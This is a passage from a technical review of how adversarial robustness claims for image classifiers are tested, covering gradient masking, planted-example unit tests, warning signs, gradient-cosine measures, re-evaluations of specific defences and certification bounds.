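The tester also tries random search with about as many attempts as the attack makes. If random search does almost as well as the attack, either the planted examples were too easy to find or the attack is poor.

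Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations were all flawed. An evaluation passed if its attack found the planted example at least 95% of the time, and 11 of the 13 failed. In one of these, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

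Two evaluations passed the test when they should have failed. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not detect this because the new classifier makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, random search alone found more than 75% of the planted examples.

### Five warning signs and a counterexample

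Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that suggest masked gradients.

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
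- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. The ballot classifier that Mahmood and colleagues tested even became more accurate under attack as the budget grew.

Each sign is a reason to distrust the attack, but it does not show how far off the measured accuracy is. Pintor and colleagues ran adaptive PGD with no limit on perturbation size against six respected robust networks, and it failed on some images for all six. Against the network by Carmon and colleagues, it failed on four of ten images when it used cross-entropy loss. Yet Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, reduced the same network's accuracy to 0% using ordinary PGD, also with no limit. The failure therefore came at least partly from the particular attack, and it does not imply that the network's accuracy at 8/255 is badly overestimated.

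The absence of all five signs is weak evidence too. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but many researchers came to treat them as a sufficient test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, still uses similar checks as evidence against masking.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network, usually to its weights, and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, using a budget of 4/255. Under ten steps of PGD, the noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient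 over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise.

The noisy network still had real robustness from its adversarial training, but its improvement over the baseline came from masking. Papers on new defences usually report that improvement. A network with a plain gradient penalty makes no random choices at test time, so this failure does not apply to it. But the counterexample shows that a defence can pass all five checks even when its apparent gain comes from masking.

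### Masking as a matter of degree

Gradients can be slightly or severely misleading, and a yes-or-no checklist doesn't measure the degree. Gomes compared several numerical measures on CIFAR-10 networks, and two worked best. The first is the cosine between the FGSM perturbation and the ten-step PGD perturbation for the same image, which is close to 1 if the gradient at the image already points towards the perturbation that PGD eventually finds. The second is the average cosine between the perturbations at consecutive PGD steps, which is low if the attack keeps changing direction.

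One of Gomes's networks used a Jacobian penalty, and another used CURE, which penalises changes in the gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a perturbation size of 8/255, and the cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD. SPSA is a query attack.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, after its collapse | 73.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
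| Feature scattering | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 | 0.48 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 | 0.67 |
| CURE | 40.5 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 33.5 | 0.77 |

Both penalised networks had cosines close to the PGD-trained network's, and their accuracy was only two or three points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. This is direct evidence that the penalties caused little masking. But the network with the Jacobian penalty had only 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. A high cosine therefore means that the gradients are useful to an attacker, but it doesn't show that the network is robust. A low cosine is also ambiguous, because the ordinary network and the collapsed network had similarly low values. Gomes warns that the values depend on the architecture, so a tester needs a robust network of the same type for comparison.

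Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used a measure of whether PGD has finished its work. If the attack stops at the image xₖ, the measure is

max over allowed δ of (x + δ − xₖ) · ∇ₓL(xₖ, y)

This is the most, to first order, that the attacker could still increase the loss by moving from xₖ to another point within the budget. A large value means that PGD stopped too early or in a bad place. A value of zero doesn't guarantee that PGD found a strong attack, because the formula also gives zero when the gradient is zero, as it was for many ballot images. A gradient penalty could lower the value simply by making gradients smaller.

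The study examined TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions for an image and for its attacked version. Two CIFAR-100 networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds had these accuracies.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable run | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
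| Unstable run | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A tester using PGD would have chosen the second network, which is about half as robust. With these settings, seven of ten runs had PGD accuracy at least eight points above Square Attack accuracy, but none did with a batch size of 512 instead of 256. In the unstable run, the measure rose sharply during training while PGD accuracy changed little. Testing a single network well therefore doesn't establish that a training method avoids masking.

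Other researchers follow the whole path of an attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, in three ways: normally, against PGD at a budget of 0.1, and against PGD at a budget of 0.2. Durgule then recorded the loss, gradient and prediction at each of 20 attack steps on 3,000 images per network.

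The average loss followed similar paths in the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies under PGD at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that a smooth, slowly rising loss does not reliably indicate robustness. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the loss paths come from attacks at a budget of 0.1. The networks had similar accuracies at that budget, 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar losses. The result does show that loss paths at a small budget can fail to predict accuracy at a larger one.

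Gradient directions were much less steady in the network trained at 0.2 than in the one trained at 0.1. At the first attack step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.20 for the network trained at 0.2 and 0.76 for the one trained at 0.1. Yet the network trained at 0.2 was slightly more accurate under attack. If its robustness is real, a network can be robust without steady gradients. But Durgule tested accuracy only with PGD, which can fail when gradients are unsteady. A query attack on the same network would help show whether it is robust or PGD failed.

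Durgule found that the number of steps before the first wrong prediction separated the networks most clearly. That measure is close to robust accuracy, since the images with no wrong prediction at any step are the ones the network still classifies correctly.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A 2024 defence had good scores and convincing gradients but was far less robust than it seemed. "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and takes predictions from several of its layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts the highest score in each layer, then the highest remaining score for each class, and uses the third-highest result for each class, so that no single layer determines the outcome.

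The gradients looked like those of a robust network. When an attacker started from a blank image and pushed it towards the class "cat", with no limit on the size of the change, the result had cat-like features. This also suggested that gradient-based attacks worked against the defence, at least for large changes.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first ran the unit test by Zimmermann and colleagues with the original evaluation code. That code found the planted example only 60% of the time. A plot of the loss showed many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random choices constant. They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 images at 8/255, and each PGD row adds to the attack in the row above.

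| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Examples made with CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random choices | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Further averaging, a different loss and other tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Better of two adaptive attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a transfer attack that used a copy of the defended network as its surrogate, with the CrossMax operation replaced. CrossMax had made the gradients misleading without making the network robust. The accuracy measured under AutoAttack was about 51 points too high, so a good AutoAttack score is not enough to show that a defence with random choices or unusual operations is robust.

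An early version of the re-test had a serious error of its own. It ran several attacks one after another and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's output rather than from the original image, so the final perturbations were up to ten times too large. In the corrected version, one program saved the attacked images and a separate one checked them against the original images and the defence. This precaution takes little effort and suits any of the tests in the sequence.

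Image-like gradients are a poor test for gradient-penalised networks too. In the penalised Swin Transformer by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the correlation between log gradient size and log edge strength was 0.57, the same as after adversarial training, compared with −0.44 after ordinary training. Testers can use such a correlation to decide where to look for robustness, but they need attacks or proofs to measure it.

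### The tests on the penalised Swin Transformer

Appendix C of the paper by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues lists checks on their ImageNet network that cover much of the sequence. All the checks used a budget of 4/255 except those that varied the budget.

| Test | Result | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger PGD | Accuracy levels off at about 54% with 100 steps | Several random starts per image |
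| Larger budgets | Accuracy falls smoothly towards zero | – |
| AutoAttack | 51.58% | – |
| Query attack | Included in AutoAttack | A separate score on all images |
| Transfer | 63.59% with an adversarially trained surrogate | Ordinary and penalised surrogates |
| Adaptive attack | AutoAttack's standard attacks | An attack designed for the penalty |
| Planted examples | None | The unit test |

Another test used 100 steps of PGD that followed the gradient itself instead of its signs. The network kept 65% accuracy, which fits the theory that using the signs makes the attack stronger under an ℓ∞ budget.

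None of these results suggests gradient masking. The direct attack beat the transferred one by almost ten points. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network's accuracy was 7.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with 50 steps and five random starts, and the adversarially trained network's was 6.8 points lower. If the penalty had hidden many adversarial examples from PGD, the penalised network's gap should have been much larger.

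They also measured how far the ImageNet networks' losses departed from a straight line between random points within the budget. Compared with the adversarially trained network, the average squared error was about 2.3 times as large for the penalised network and about 430 times as large for the network with ordinary training. This is evidence against the penalised network having a jagged loss like the one in "Ensemble everything everywhere", although random points can miss a narrow direction in which the loss rises steeply.

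Of the missing tests, a separate Square Attack score would help to diagnose masking, but it probably wouldn't lower the 51.58% much because AutoAttack has already tried Square Attack on the remaining images. An adaptive attack or a transfer attack from a penalised surrogate could lower it more. The single transfer test was easy to pass because it used an adversarially trained surrogate, and attacks from such models transferred poorly in Roth and colleagues' experiments. The unit test would help show whether the attacks can find adversarial examples despite the flattened loss around each image.

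### What certification would add

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, whereas certification gives a lower limit. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a particular image, and masked gradients cannot affect that proof. If attacks left 52% accuracy and a method certified 30% of the images as correctly classified and robust, the true figure would lie between 30% and 52%. The 22% that survived the attacks but weren't certified might still be robust, because the method can fail to certify robust images.

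Certification methods calculate a bound on how much the network's output can change, and training can improve that bound. Randomised smoothing, which may combine 1,000 noisy predictions per image, gives a guarantee that holds with high probability for the combined prediction, not for the original network. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues noted that certified methods had not yet reached the robustness of adversarial training.

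The norm of a guarantee also matters. An ℓ2 guarantee of 0.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.33/255. That is about a twelfth of the budget at which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their network.

Finlay and Oberman estimated the error of the linear approximation from samples, which is the only reason their bound for gradient-penalised networks does not certify robustness. A proven upper limit on that error across the whole perturbation budget would make the bound a guarantee.
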